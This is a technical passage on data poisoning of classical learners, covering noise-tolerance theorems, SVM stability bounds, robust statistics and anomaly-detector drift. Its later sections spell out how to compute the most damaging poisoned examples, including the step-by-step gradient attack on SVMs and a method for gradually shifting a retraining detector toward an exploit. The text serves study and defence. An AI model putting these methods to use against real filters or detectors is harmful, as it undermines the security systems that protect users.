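Among the examples labelled spam in world 1, u now turns up with probability (1 − η)ε, because it comes from clean data, and w with probability η, because it comes from the attacker. In world 2, these two probabilities are exchanged. The worlds produce identical data when

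(1 − η)ε = η, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε).

The table shows the average counts for ε = 0.1, in a training set of 2,200 messages of which the attacker supplies 200.

| Kind of message | Clean, world 1 | Attacker, world 1 | Clean, world 2 | Attacker, world 2 | What the learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v: both words | 900 spam | none | 900 spam | none | 900 spam |
| u: "cheap" only | 100 spam | 100 legitimate | 100 legitimate | 100 spam | 100 of each |
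| w: "urgent" only | 100 legitimate | 100 spam | 100 spam | 100 legitimate | 100 of each |
| x: neither word | 900 legitimate | none | 900 legitimate | none | 900 legitimate |

If a filter blocks messages that contain only "cheap", it blocks 10 per cent of legitimate mail in world 2; if it lets them through, it lets through 10 per cent of spam in world 1. The data look the same in both worlds, so the learner can only guess which one is real, and a larger sample does not help. An attacker with a rate above 9.1 per cent can produce the same data by supplying honest examples part of the time. At a lower rate the attack fails, because the honest labels on u and w outnumber the false ones.

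The attacker uses only ordinary kinds of mail, so no message looks odd, and leaves the 1,800 messages of kinds v and x alone. Random flips at 9.1 per cent would have left ten out of eleven labels on u correct, and the learner would have had no trouble. The attacker instead puts the same number of errors on u, where clean examples are scarce, so the labels there are as likely to be wrong as right.

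Kearns and Li also prove that learners are much more vulnerable when they see only one class. For example, a network monitor might train only on supposedly normal traffic, where one of 51 rare services is forbidden and the other 50 together make up 10 per cent of honest traffic. An attacker who uses the forbidden service as often as each of the other 50 makes all 51 look alike. The monitor must then either reject them all, which flags 10 per cent of honest traffic, or accept at least one that may be the forbidden service. A noise rate of about 0.2 per cent is enough to cause this problem for a monitor that must succeed with a probability of more than 98 per cent. Random errors can do the same damage here if all hostile traffic uses the forbidden service. A learner with labelled examples of both classes could see which service the hostile traffic uses.

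### What a learner can still achieve

Below the limit, Kearns and Li show that a learner can reach error ε if the noise rate η is less than ε/4. It does this by finding a rule that disagrees with at most a share ε/2 of the examples in each class. For example, if ε is 10 per cent and η is 2 per cent, the correct rule disagrees only with examples that the attacker supplied, so on average with at most 2 per cent. A rule that is wrong on 10 per cent of clean spam disagrees with at least 9.8 per cent of the examples labelled spam, even if it agrees with all of the attacker's examples. With a large enough sample, the ε/2 threshold of 5 per cent separates the two rules.

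For a finite family of rules H and a permitted failure probability δ, their proof requires (24/ε)(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) examples of each class. Suppose each rule is a list of words from a vocabulary of 1,000, and a message counts as spam if it contains all the words on the list. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such rules, so with ε = 10 per cent and δ = 5 per cent the learner needs about 167,000 messages of each class. The factor of four in ε/4 allows for chance variation in a sample of this size. With unlimited data, the same counting argument works as long as η is below (1 − η)ε, which is the same limit as in the impossibility theorem.

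So an attacker who controls a small share of the data can prevent perfect learning, but cannot necessarily do much more. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, a learner of this kind has an error only slightly above 4 per cent at worst. The dictionary attack did far more damage to SpamBayes at the same rate. Part of the difference is that the theorem assumes some rule in the family fits the clean data perfectly, which is rarely true of real mail. But SpamBayes also scores words separately instead of looking for the rule with the fewest disagreements, and the attack exploits this. Much of the harm from poisoning comes from the training method rather than from any absolute limit on what can be learned from the data.

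### An attacker who sees the sample first

In malicious noise, the attacker may replace only randomly selected examples. In nasty noise, the attacker sees the whole clean sample before choosing which examples to overwrite, again up to a share of about η. This model fits an insider who can edit the stored training data, and to some extent the buyer of expired domains, who picks which images to change. Nasty noise includes adversarial label noise, because the attacker may change only labels.

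Overwriting an example removes a true example and adds a false one. In the two-word example, an attacker who can choose which messages to overwrite can make the two worlds identical by relabelling only half of the clean messages of kinds u and w. This takes 5 per cent of the messages instead of 9.1.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the difference goes beyond such constant factors. It doesn't for a learner with unlimited computing time, because a brute-force search for the rule with the fewest disagreements brings the error down to some constant times η in both models. Blanc and colleagues therefore studied learners that must finish in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

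Whether nasty noise is harder to learn from than malicious noise depends on what the learner may assume about the clean data. If the learner must work for every distribution, the two models are essentially equivalent. Whenever an efficient learner exists for malicious noise at rate η, another exists for nasty noise at the same rate, with a relative increase in error of at most 1 per cent. Part of the reason is that deleting clean examples has the same effect as changing the distribution they come from, and a learner that works for every distribution also works for the changed one.

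If the learner may rely on one known distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large. For any ratio r, such as 100, Blanc and colleagues construct a family of rules that an efficient learner can learn under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient learner can learn to even 51 per cent accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In the construction, the labels in one part of the data encode a secret key, and without the key the labels in the rest look random. An attacker who can only add examples can contradict parts of the key, but the learner detects the contradictions and treats those parts as missing. Overwriting the original examples lets an attacker change the key without leaving any contradiction.

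Blanc and colleagues call this family of rules artificial, and the result is not a claim about spam filters. They also show that the gap shrinks to a factor of two for learners that ignore contradictory examples, meaning learners whose output stays the same if someone adds the same message twice, once with each label. An efficient learner of this type that tolerates malicious noise at rate η can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2.

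A contradictory pair, meaning the same message with both labels, doesn't affect which classifier minimises disagreements, since every classifier gets exactly one of the two labels wrong. It can affect an SVM. The hinge losses of the pair add up to 2 if the message lies inside the margin, but to 1 + |f(x)| if it lies outside. A pair with a score of 10 therefore adds 11 to the total loss, and training can lower that loss by reducing the score. Random noise can affect an SVM in the same way, because it produces many contradictory pairs.

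### Tolerance by design

*Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a textbook chapter, shows how easily a sensible learning algorithm can fail to tolerate random noise. The filter described earlier calls a message spam if it contains every word on a list. The simplest way to learn the list is to start with the whole vocabulary and remove any word that is missing from some spam message. This works on clean data, but a single blank message wrongly labelled as spam removes every word from the list.

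*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) developed the chapter's remedy, the statistical query model. The learner has access only to frequencies, such as the share of messages containing "invoice" that are spam, and not to individual examples. Random noise distorts this share the same way it distorts an error rate, so the learner can reverse the distortion. If the observed share is q, the true share is (q − η)/(1 − 2η). For example, when η = 0.3, an observed share of 38 per cent means a true share of 20 per cent. A learner that doesn't know η can try several values and keep the classifier with the lowest error on the noisy data.

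Algorithms built in this way tolerate random noise, but they correct for it with the same noise rate η for every message. In the two-word example, half of the messages of kind u carry the label "spam". Correcting that fraction for a noise rate of 9.1 per cent, or any other rate, still gives one half. Label-noise corrections for SVMs that assume a single flip rate have the same weakness.

Ordinary SVM training has no such correction, and it minimises the hinge loss rather than the number of errors. Angluin and Laird proved that minimising disagreements is NP-complete even for word-list rules, each of which is a simple linear classifier, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. The hinge loss makes training manageable because it is convex. But the identity at the start of this section applies to error counts and does not carry over to the hinge loss.

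### When random noise defeats a convex loss

*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) showed how badly random label noise can harm boosting. Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simpler ones. If each simple classifier outputs one feature, the vote is a linear classifier without an offset, and training chooses the weights that minimise a loss.

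Long and Servedio's theorem covers any convex loss that never rises as y·f(x) grows, has a continuous slope that is negative at zero, and falls towards zero as y·f(x) becomes large. The logistic loss used in logistic regression meets these conditions. For every such loss and every noise rate between zero and one half, there are four examples, two of them identical, that some linear classifier labels perfectly, but the linear classifier that minimises the loss under random label noise gets two of the four wrong. More data would not help, because the theorem applies to the loss over the exact noisy distribution, as if the sample were infinite.

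The hinge loss falls just outside the theorem because its slope jumps where y·f(x) = 1. A short calculation with 30 per cent noise shows that the theorem's construction still defeats it. There are two features, and all four examples are spam: one at (1, 0), two at (0.1, −0.1) and one at (0.1, 0.5). Without noise, the weights (10, 0) give every example a score of at least 1 and a hinge loss of zero. With noise, three in ten copies of the first example are labelled "legitimate", and each of these copies has a hinge loss of 11. Losses this large favour smaller weights. The table compares two sets of smaller weights by their average loss over correct and flipped labels.

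| Example | Copies | Score with weights (1, 0) | Loss per copy | Score with weights (1, 1.8) | Loss per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 2 | 0.1 | 0.96 | −0.08 | 1.03 |
| (0.1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Total loss | | | 3.48 | | 3.26 |

The weights (1, 0) classify every example correctly, but the weights (1, 1.8) have the lowest loss, even though they get both copies of the second example wrong. Their much better score on the last example lowers the loss by more than the two narrow mistakes raise it. An offset would solve this particular problem by calling everything spam, but adding the mirror image of each example with the label "legitimate" rules out that solution.

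A strong penalty on the weights also fixes the problem on this dataset, because it keeps every score inside the margin. There, a contradictory pair has a total loss of 2 whatever the classifier, so the pairs cancel again. Long and Servedio show that a penalty doesn't always work, at least for boosting with a fixed limit on the sum of the absolute weights. For any such limit, they construct another dataset on which the classifier gets nearly half of the examples wrong. But the limit would cause the same mistakes on that dataset without any noise, so this second result reflects excessive regularisation more than noise. Stopping the training early doesn't help either.

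These are worst cases, and the four examples depend on the loss and the noise rate. They also need a small margin, and Long and Servedio leave open whether convex methods can tolerate noise up to a rate that depends on the margin. Long and Servedio also tested larger datasets, with 4,000 examples and 21 features that each took the value −1 or 1. A simple majority vote of the features classified all the clean examples correctly. After 10 per cent of the labels were flipped at random, three boosting methods had average training errors of 27, 30 and 33 per cent. On the same labels, the majority vote would have been wrong only on the flipped ones, about 10 per cent. These datasets were also designed to be hard for boosting, so the experiment doesn't show how often real data cause such errors.

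Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, dispute the usual reading of the result, arguing that the fault lies with linear separators and not with convex losses or the training algorithms. Long and Servedio had made the related observation that a linear classifier can't choose its score for each example freely, so it has to trade many errors with small losses against a few with large losses. In the table above, a classifier that could score each example separately would give all of them a score of 1 and make no mistakes. An SVM with a sufficiently narrow RBF kernel comes close to this.

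This reply explains the problem for users of linear classifiers but does not solve it. The theorem applies directly to unpenalised logistic regression without an offset, so a convex training problem does not guarantee that a linear classifier tolerates even random label noise. A more flexible classifier may well tolerate random noise, but that tolerance does not protect it against chosen errors. In the two-word example, the messages that contain only "cheap" have 100 spam labels and 100 legitimate ones, so even a classifier that scores every kind of message separately cannot determine from those labels which class is correct.

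## Why can a few chosen examples move a linear or kernel classifier?

An attacker often needs far fewer false examples against a particular training method than in Kearns and Li's proof. The simplest linear classifier shows why.

### A cut halfway between two means

Take a classifier with one feature. It computes the mean of each class, puts a cut halfway between the two means, and predicts "positive" for anything at or above the cut. The clean data are 50 negative examples at −1 and 50 positive examples at +1, so the cut is at 0.

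An attacker adds one example at position R with the label "negative". The mean of the negative class becomes (R − 50)/51, and the cut moves to

½ × ((R − 50)/51 + 1) = (1 + R)/102.

At R = 101 the cut is at 1, where the clean positive examples lie. If R is any larger, all 50 fall on the wrong side. One bad example in a training set of 101 can therefore make the classifier wrong on half of the clean data.

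Now suppose the system rejects any input outside the range from −3 to 3. A single example at 3 moves the cut only to 0.04, and k of them move it to 2k/(50 + k). To push the cut past 1, the attacker needs more than 50 examples, which would make up over a third of the training set. The table compares several attacks.

| Examples added | New cut |
|---|---|
| 1 negative at 101 | 1 |
| 10 negative at 3 | 0.33 |
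| 10 negative at 1 | 0.17 |
| 5 negative at 3 and 5 positive at −3 | 0 |
| 5 negative at 1 and 5 positive at −1 | 0 |

The last row resembles random label noise, with ten mislabelled examples at typical positions, five in each class. Both class means move towards zero by the same amount, so the cut stays where it was. If all ten errors push the same way, the cut moves to 0.17, and placing them at the edge of the permitted range doubles the shift. Extreme positions do not move the cut if the examples push in opposite directions. The attacker therefore does better than chance by pushing in one direction and using extreme positions, though the size of the feasible set limits how extreme they can be.

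Moving the cut does not always cause many errors. A cut at 0.33 misclassifies none of the clean examples, because they all lie at −1 or +1. Suppose instead that each class is normally distributed around its mean with a standard deviation of 1. The original cut then misclassifies 16 per cent of each class. A cut at 0.33 misclassifies 25 per cent of the positive class and 9 per cent of the negative class, so the average error rises only from 16 to 17 per cent. If the positive class is spam, this shift helps a spammer but does little for an attacker who wants to make the filter worse in general.

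### One example against an SVM

In an SVM, no multiplier α can exceed C, so an added example directly contributes a vector of length at most C‖φ(x)‖ to the weight vector w. With a linear kernel, this limit grows with the example's distance from the origin and has no maximum if inputs are unbounded. With an RBF kernel, ‖φ(x)‖² = K(x, x) = 1, so the direct contribution is at most C wherever the attacker puts the example.

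Suppose a linear SVM without an offset, with C = 1, trains on the same 100 clean examples. Its score is f(x) = wx, and the best weight is w = 1. The attacker again adds a negative example at 101, which has a hinge loss of 102 at this weight. Lowering w by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss of each clean example, or 10 in total, but subtracts 10.1 from the loss of the attacker's example. Training therefore lowers w past zero to −1/101, where the attacker's example has no loss. The boundary is still at 0, but the labels on its two sides have swapped, so the classifier gets all 100 clean examples wrong. The same example would make an SVM with an offset label everything negative, which is a little better.

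Below a certain distance, though, the attack has no effect. One example at 99 leaves w at exactly 1. Ten examples at 3 also leave it at 1, although they were enough to move the cut between the class means. The attacker would need 34 examples at 3, a quarter of the training set, to reverse this SVM.

The clean examples counteract the attacker's example because their multipliers can rise. Before the attack, these multipliers add up to 1. With the attacker's example at 101, each of them reaches the maximum of 1, so together they contribute 100 to w, against −100.01 from the attacker's example. In an SVM with an offset, the condition Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0 also forces the other multipliers to change when a new example has a nonzero multiplier, and the offset can change too. Biggio and colleagues had to account for all these changes in their 2012 attack, which moves a poisoned example step by step to where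 it does the most harm. With the linear kernel, they also had to confine the example to a box, because otherwise they could increase the damage without limit by moving it further away.

An RBF kernel makes the example at 101 harmless here, because its similarity to anything near −1 or +1 is practically zero. Limiting the length of the feature vectors also helps. In a filter that records a 1 or a 0 for each of 10,000 words, a typical message with 100 different words has length 10, and a message containing the whole vocabulary has length 100. If the filter counts repeated words, the length has no maximum. Dividing every vector by its own length gives them all length 1, which bounds even the linear kernel.

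### How far can the weights move?

The attacker may replace several examples at once, and each may change the multipliers of the others. For an SVM without an offset, a short argument still bounds their combined effect. Suppose that ‖φ(x)‖ is at most κ for every permitted input, and that training minimises (λ/2)‖w‖² plus the mean hinge loss over n examples. Replacing k of these examples changes the solution from w to w′.

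Write gᵢ for the slope of example i's hinge loss with respect to the weights, measured at w, and g′ᵢ for the slope at w′. Each slope is a vector of length at most κ. At a minimum the slopes of the penalty and the losses cancel, so

λw + (1/n) Σ gᵢ = 0 and λw′ + (1/n) Σ g′ᵢ = 0.

Subtract the second equation from the first and take the inner product with w − w′. For each example that the attacker left alone, the term (gᵢ − g′ᵢ)·(w − w′) cannot be negative, because the slope of a convex function never falls along a straight line. Dropping these terms leaves the k examples removed and the k inserted, whose 2k slopes each have length at most κ. This gives

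λ‖w − w′‖² ≤ (2κk/n) × ‖w − w′‖, and therefore ‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2κk/(λn).

With κ = 1, λ = 0.01, n = 10,000 and k = 100, the bound is 2. A test point's score changes by at most this bound times the length of φ for that point. So if the length is at most 1 and the original score is above 2 or below −2, no choice of 100 replacements can change the prediction. Protecting every point with a score beyond ±1, the edge of the margin, would require limiting the attacker to fewer than 50 replacements, or half a per cent of the data.

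This holds for an attacker who knows all the data and the training method. It fails for an ordinary SVM with an offset, because the penalty does not apply to the offset.

With C = 1/(λn), the same bound is 2κCk. As the training set grows, the bound for a fixed k therefore shrinks if the engineer keeps λ fixed, but stays the same if the engineer keeps C fixed.

| Training examples | Replaced by attacker | Bound with λ = 0.01 | Bound with C = 0.01 |
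|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 20 |

The bound depends on the attacker's share of the data when λ is fixed, but on the number of poisoned examples when C is fixed, so extra clean data do not tighten it in the second case. If C is fixed and the attacker adds examples instead of replacing them, each one can move w by at most κC. An example's direct contribution to w is also limited to κC, so changes in the other multipliers cannot take the total beyond that limit.

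The bound is useful only if κ is small. For the filter with 10,000 words and no rescaling, κ is 100 and the bound in the first row becomes 200. But setting w to zero gives an objective of 1 on any dataset, and at λ = 0.01 any w longer than about 14 would give a higher objective. Training therefore never produces a w longer than that, so a bound of 200 rules out nothing. Image data have a similar problem. The handwritten digits in the 2012 attack had 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so an image could have a length of up to 28. A single added image could in principle move w a long way, even though every pixel stayed within a narrow range.

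### The price of heavier regularisation

Since λ is in the denominator, a defender can tighten the bound by raising λ. However, this also means that any small group of examples, including genuine ones, has less influence on the classifier.

For example, suppose a training set has 200 messages with two features. 100 are legitimate messages at (−1, 0), and 95 are spam at (1, 0). The other five are a rare kind of spam at (−0.6, 0.8), which is close to legitimate mail on the first feature but differs on the second. All the vectors have length 1, and the SVM has no offset.

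| λ | Weights | Score of common spam | Score of rare spam | Bound if the attacker replaces 5 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.2) | 1 | −0.44 | 0.5 |

At λ = 0.01, the filter classifies every message correctly, but the bound is too loose to guarantee anything about an attack with five messages. At λ = 0.1, replacing five training messages provably cannot change the prediction for common spam or legitimate mail. But the filter now lets through all the rare spam, which is 5 per cent of the spam, because the penalty limits the influence of five genuine messages of an unusual kind just as it limits the influence of five poisoned ones.

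Beyond a certain point, raising λ brings no more security. Once λ is at least κ², every training example lies inside the margin or on its edge, and the solution is

w = (1/(λn)) Σ yᵢφ(xᵢ).

If the classes are the same size, this vector points from the mean of the negative class to the mean of the positive class, so the SVM has become a classifier based on class means. Increasing λ further shrinks the scores and the bound by the same factor, so it doesn't change any predictions or protect any more test points.

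The best λ also depends on the amount of data, because with more examples a kernel method can use a weaker penalty and fit finer detail. *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2007) proves that kernel regression approaches the lowest possible loss if λ falls to zero slowly enough. For losses that grow linearly, such as the absolute error, λ falls slowly enough if λ²n keeps growing. Setting λ to n to the power −¼ meets this condition, and gives 0.1 for 10,000 examples and 0.01 for 100 million. At the same poisoning rate, the stability bound is then ten times as large for the larger training set. Lowering λ as the data grows is the usual way to make a kernel method more accurate, but it also weakens the stability guarantee. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so it doesn't rule out a method that avoids this conflict.

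### Influence functions and the breakdown point

Statisticians had studied the effect of a few bad observations long before anyone poisoned a spam filter. One of their tools is the influence function, due to the statistician Frank Hampel. Suppose that a method computes a result T from a distribution P. Now move a small share ε of the probability to a single point z, and divide the change in T by ε. The influence of z is the limit of this ratio as ε goes to zero:

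IF(z) = lim [T((1 − ε)P + εΔ_z) − T(P)] / ε,

where Δ_z is the distribution that puts all its probability on z. For the mean, the influence of z is z minus the mean, so it grows without limit as z moves away. For the median of a normal distribution it is bounded, because a point far above the median counts no more than a point just above it.

For kernel regression with a smooth loss, Christmann and Steinwart derive an influence function in which a contaminating point's effect depends on two factors. The first is the slope of the loss at that point, which depends on how badly the point's label fits the current prediction. The second depends on φ(x), and therefore on how extreme the point's features are. A loss with a bounded slope, such as the logistic loss, limits the first factor, and a bounded kernel, such as the RBF kernel, limits the second. Polynomial kernels are unbounded if the inputs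 are unbounded.

The formula needs a twice-differentiable loss, which excludes losses with a kink. For these, the 2007 paper instead bounds the effect of a finite share ε of contamination. The bound has the same form as the stability bound above, including the factor 1/λ. Most of the results have counterparts for classification. Christmann and Steinwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, had already given conditions under which a classifier's influence function exists and is bounded, with SVMs and kernel logistic regression as special cases. They argued that many existing convex methods are robust.

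A small simulation in the 2007 paper compares the two kinds of kernel. It fits a regression to 101 points close to a straight line, with x between −5 and 5, then adds one, two or three points at x = 100 and y = 0. The added points strongly affect the fit with a linear kernel, but predictions with an RBF kernel remain stable.

Christmann and Steinwart also warn against expecting robust predictions in a region with few or no training data, because a single point there may have a large effect. The same is true of an RBF classifier. If an attacker puts one example far from all the clean data, that example's term dominates the scores around it. This hardly affects ordinary test mail, but it may be enough for a targeted attack.

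"Robust" in this literature means only that influence is bounded, which is weaker than the word suggests. With κ = 1 and λ = 0.01, the stability bound still allows w to move by up to 200 times the fraction of examples replaced. Hampel's function describes the effect of a vanishingly small contamination at one point, but an attacker may control several per cent of the data and choose those examples together.

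The breakdown point, which measures resistance to larger contaminations, is the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad value can do this to the mean of a sample of any size, but about half the data must be bad to do it to the median. In the class-means example, a cut halfway between the medians would stay at 0 even if the attacker added 49 negative examples.

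Medians do less well when the clean data are spread out. Take the normal distributions from before, with ten poisoned examples among the 60 labelled negative. The class median moves to roughly the 60th percentile of the clean examples, which puts the cut at 0.13. With means and inputs limited to 3, the same number of poisoned examples moved it to 0.33. Medians reduce the damage, but the attacker no longer needs extreme values. Ten poisoned examples anywhere above the new median have the same effect, so a check for outliers may miss them.

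The breakdown point can be misleading for an SVM. The penalty keeps the weights finite whatever the attacker does, so in this sense they never break down, yet the example at 101 reversed every prediction with a weight of only −0.01. *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (2014) studies a variant that can set aside a share μ of the training examples as outliers. With suitable settings, the breakdown point of its decision function without the offset is exactly μ. The guarantee that includes the offset is slightly weaker, and the paper proves a tighter one for bounded kernels than for kernels in general. Below the breakdown point, an attacker cannot drive the classifier's scores to infinity, but the scores may still be wrong.

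### Dragging a detector's centre

A limit on inputs may not hold for long when a detector retrains on the traffic it accepts. Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov analyse this in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* for the detector described earlier, which accepts anything within a radius r of the mean of its n training points. The attacker knows where the centre is at every step and wants the detector to accept an exploit that lies outside the radius.

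The attacker's best choice is always a point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the exploit. Each point moves the centre by about r/n, and the region moves with it, so the next point can lie slightly further out. The updated detector accepts each point when it arrives, even if the original detector would have rejected it.

How far the centre moves depends on how much old data the detector keeps. If it keeps everything, each new point counts for less than the one before, and after i attack points the centre has moved by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. But such a detector adapts poorly to legitimate changes in traffic, so practical detectors usually keep a fixed number of points. The centre then moves at a constant speed, covering i/n radii after i attack points. Both results assume that the attacker supplies all the new data.

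Honest traffic limits how far an attacker can move the centre on average. If a share ν of new points comes from the attacker and the honest ones still average to the original centre, the honest points pull the centre back more strongly the further it has moved. At a distance of D radii, the two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D. The average shift therefore cannot exceed ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. The table applies the three formulas to a detector that starts with 1,000 points.

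| Shift wanted, in radii | Attack points if all data are kept | Attack points with a fixed window | Share of traffic needed against honest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 15% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |

Kloft and Laskov also tried a rule for discarding old data in which each new point replaces its nearest neighbour. In simulations the centre still moved at a constant speed, although one might expect the rule to preserve the variety of the honest points and slow the attack. The centre moved faster when there were more features, and with many features the rule was less secure than removing an average point.

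They then tested the attack on 2,950 real web requests and exploits from 20 classes. The features were counts of three-byte sequences, with each vector scaled to unit length because large differences in request size had made the detector inaccurate. With full control of the new data, the attacker had to overwrite at most 35 per cent of the 250 training points, and for some exploits none. These exploits were easy targets because, with a larger training set, they lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region.

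Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker whose data is mixed with honest traffic would need to supply between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the total traffic, depending on the exploit (they give the range as 5 to 20 per cent in their text). For one exploit against Microsoft's web server, the predicted threshold was 15.2 per cent. In a simulation, the attack failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16 per cent.

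The formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting the honest points. As the centre moves, some of them fall outside the radius and no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest storing new traffic, perhaps for 24 hours, and measuring the false-alarm rate before training on it. If the operator stops the updates whenever this rate exceeds 0.5 per cent, an attacker with 5 per cent of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.058 radii on average, compared with 0.053 if the detector accepted every honest point. Even 5 per cent of the traffic may be hard to generate on a busy public site, though one compromised machine might easily supply it on a quiet internal server.

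## How does an attacker compute the most damaging examples?

When a classifier sets its threshold halfway between two class means, a bad example obviously does the most harm at the edge of the permitted range. With an SVM and hundreds of features, the attacker can't find the most harmful position by inspection and has to search for it, because moving the bad example may change the other examples' multipliers.

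### One optimisation problem inside another

Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write the search in a general form that covers the earlier attacks on two-class learners:

choose P from the feasible set to maximise L(V, ŵ), where ŵ is the w that minimises J(T ∪ P, w).

T is the clean training data, P is the set of poisoned examples, and V is a held-out set of clean examples that stands in for future mail. J is the learner's training objective, which for an SVM is the hinge loss plus a penalty on the weights. L is the trained model's loss on V. The attacker controls only P and must predict how it will affect training. For a targeted attack, the attacker fills V with the target inputs, gives them the labels the model should predict, and minimises L instead of maximising it.

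The attacker has to retrain the model to test each candidate P. A black-and-white image of 784 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10²³⁶, so nobody can try them all even for one poisoned image. The outer problem is also non-convex, even when training is convex, so a search that improves its candidate in small steps can stop at a poor one.

The six invented messages that introduced the SVM show how this happens. With C = ½, their classifier was f(x) = ½x − 2, where x is the number of sales words. Suppose an attacker supplied the message that has seven sales words and is labelled "legitimate", and suppose a second feature, the number of links, is zero for all six messages. The attacker's held-out set is a single spam message with five sales words and two links. Its score is 0.5, so the filter catches it, and its hinge loss is also 0.5.

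If the attacker adds an eighth sales word to their own message, the held-out loss stays at 0.5. With nine it rises to 0.75, where it stays up to 16. A search that uses only the slope would stop at seven words, where the slope is zero, and never reach nine. Adding links works much better.

| Links in the attack message | Its multiplier α | Weight per link | Score of the held-out spam | Held-out hinge loss |
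|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.28 | −0.83 | −1.17 | 2.17 |

One link is enough to get the held-out spam past the filter. Two links do the most damage, and adding a third reduces the damage.

### Following the slope

The attack that Biggio and colleagues published in 2012 starts from a real example and moves it in small steps:

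1. Train the SVM on the clean data. Copy an example from the class under attack and give the copy the label of the other class.
2. Add the copy to the training set and update the SVM.
3. Calculate the direction in which moving the copy would raise the held-out hinge loss fastest.
4. Move the copy a small fixed distance in that direction and return to step 2. Stop when the loss hardly rises any more.

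The third step is the difficult one. An attacker could estimate the slope by changing one feature at a time and retraining, but with 784 pixels that would take 784 training runs for every step. Biggio and colleagues calculate it from conditions that the trained SVM must satisfy. Write Q_ij for yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), the similarity of two examples with a plus sign if their labels agree and a minus sign if they differ. Every margin support vector i lies exactly on the edge of the margin, and the multipliers balance between the classes:

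Σⱼ Q_ij αⱼ + yᵢb = 1, and Σⱼ yⱼαⱼ = 0.

Both conditions must still hold after the attack point has moved slightly. Reserve points keep a multiplier of 0 and error support vectors keep C, so only the margin support vectors' multipliers and the offset b can adjust. Let Δ stand for the change per unit of movement, and let c be the attack point. Then, with both sums running over the margin support vectors only,

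Σⱼ Q_ij Δαⱼ + yᵢΔb = −α_c ΔQ_ic for every margin support vector i, and Σⱼ yⱼΔαⱼ = 0.

With s margin support vectors, this is a system of s + 1 linear equations in s + 1 unknowns, which a computer can solve quickly. The left-hand side is the same whichever feature the attacker changes, so the attacker needs only one matrix inversion for all 784 pixels.

In the example, the margin support vectors are the legitimate message with two sales words and the spam with six. Adding one sales word to the attack message gives

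4Δα₂ − 12Δα₆ − Δb = −1,
−12Δα₂ + 36Δα₆ + Δb = 3,
−Δα₂ + Δα₆ = 0.

The solution is Δα₂ = Δα₆ = 1/8 and Δb = 0. The two multipliers rise from 3/8 to 1/2, just enough to cancel the attacker's move, which is why the eighth sales word had no effect. Since 1/2 is the maximum, they can't cancel any further move in the same direction. For links, the right-hand sides are zero because neither margin support vector contains any, so no other multiplier changes and the attack message has its full effect on the weight for links.

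The held-out loss follows from these changes. For each held-out example k whose loss is not zero, the loss changes at the rate

−(Σⱼ Q_kj Δαⱼ + α_c ΔQ_kc + y_kΔb),

and the attacker adds up these rates over the whole held-out set. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the minus sign.) The middle term is the attack point's direct effect, and the other two come from the adjustment of the margin support vectors and the offset. For an extra link in the example, only the middle term matters, and the rate is 1, as in the first rows of the table.

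All of this assumes that no example changes its kind, which is no longer true when the third link is added. At about 2.2 links, the attack message reaches the edge of the margin and turns from an error support vector into a margin support vector, and its multiplier begins to fall. The equations at two links predict a loss of 3.5 for three links, but the true loss is 2.17. Biggio and colleagues had no good way to calculate how far a point can move before some example changes its kind, so they used a small fixed step and updated the exact solution after each step with the incremental method of Cauwenberghs and Poggio. The usual alternative is to try several step lengths and keep the best, but updating the SVM after a long step may take too much computation.

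The attack point can also become a reserve point. Its multiplier α_c is then zero, so the slope is zero and the search stops. This can happen if the starting copy lies too close to the class whose label it now carries, so Biggio and colleagues recommend starting well inside the other class.

Changing the kernel affects only the ΔQ terms. For the linear kernel, the slope of x_i·x_c with respect to x_c is x_i, so the direction depends on the attack point's position only through the multipliers and the kinds of support vector. For the polynomial kernel (x·z + R)^d, the slope is d(x_i·x_c + R)^(d−1) x_i. For the RBF kernel, it is γK(x_i, x_c)(x_i − x_c) in the paper's notation, so an example affects the direction only if the attack point is fairly near it. With each kernel, the search moves the input itself, such as an image, rather than a point in the expanded space.

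### One added image

Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack on artificial data with two features, so that they could compare its search with a map of the true loss. They made the map by retraining the SVM for attack points all over a square. The classes were round clouds of points centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), with 25 training examples in each class and 500 held-out ones. With the RBF kernel, the search reached a good local peak in the loss, which also happened to give the highest error rate on the map. With the linear kernel, the search ended in a corner of the box they had confined it to.

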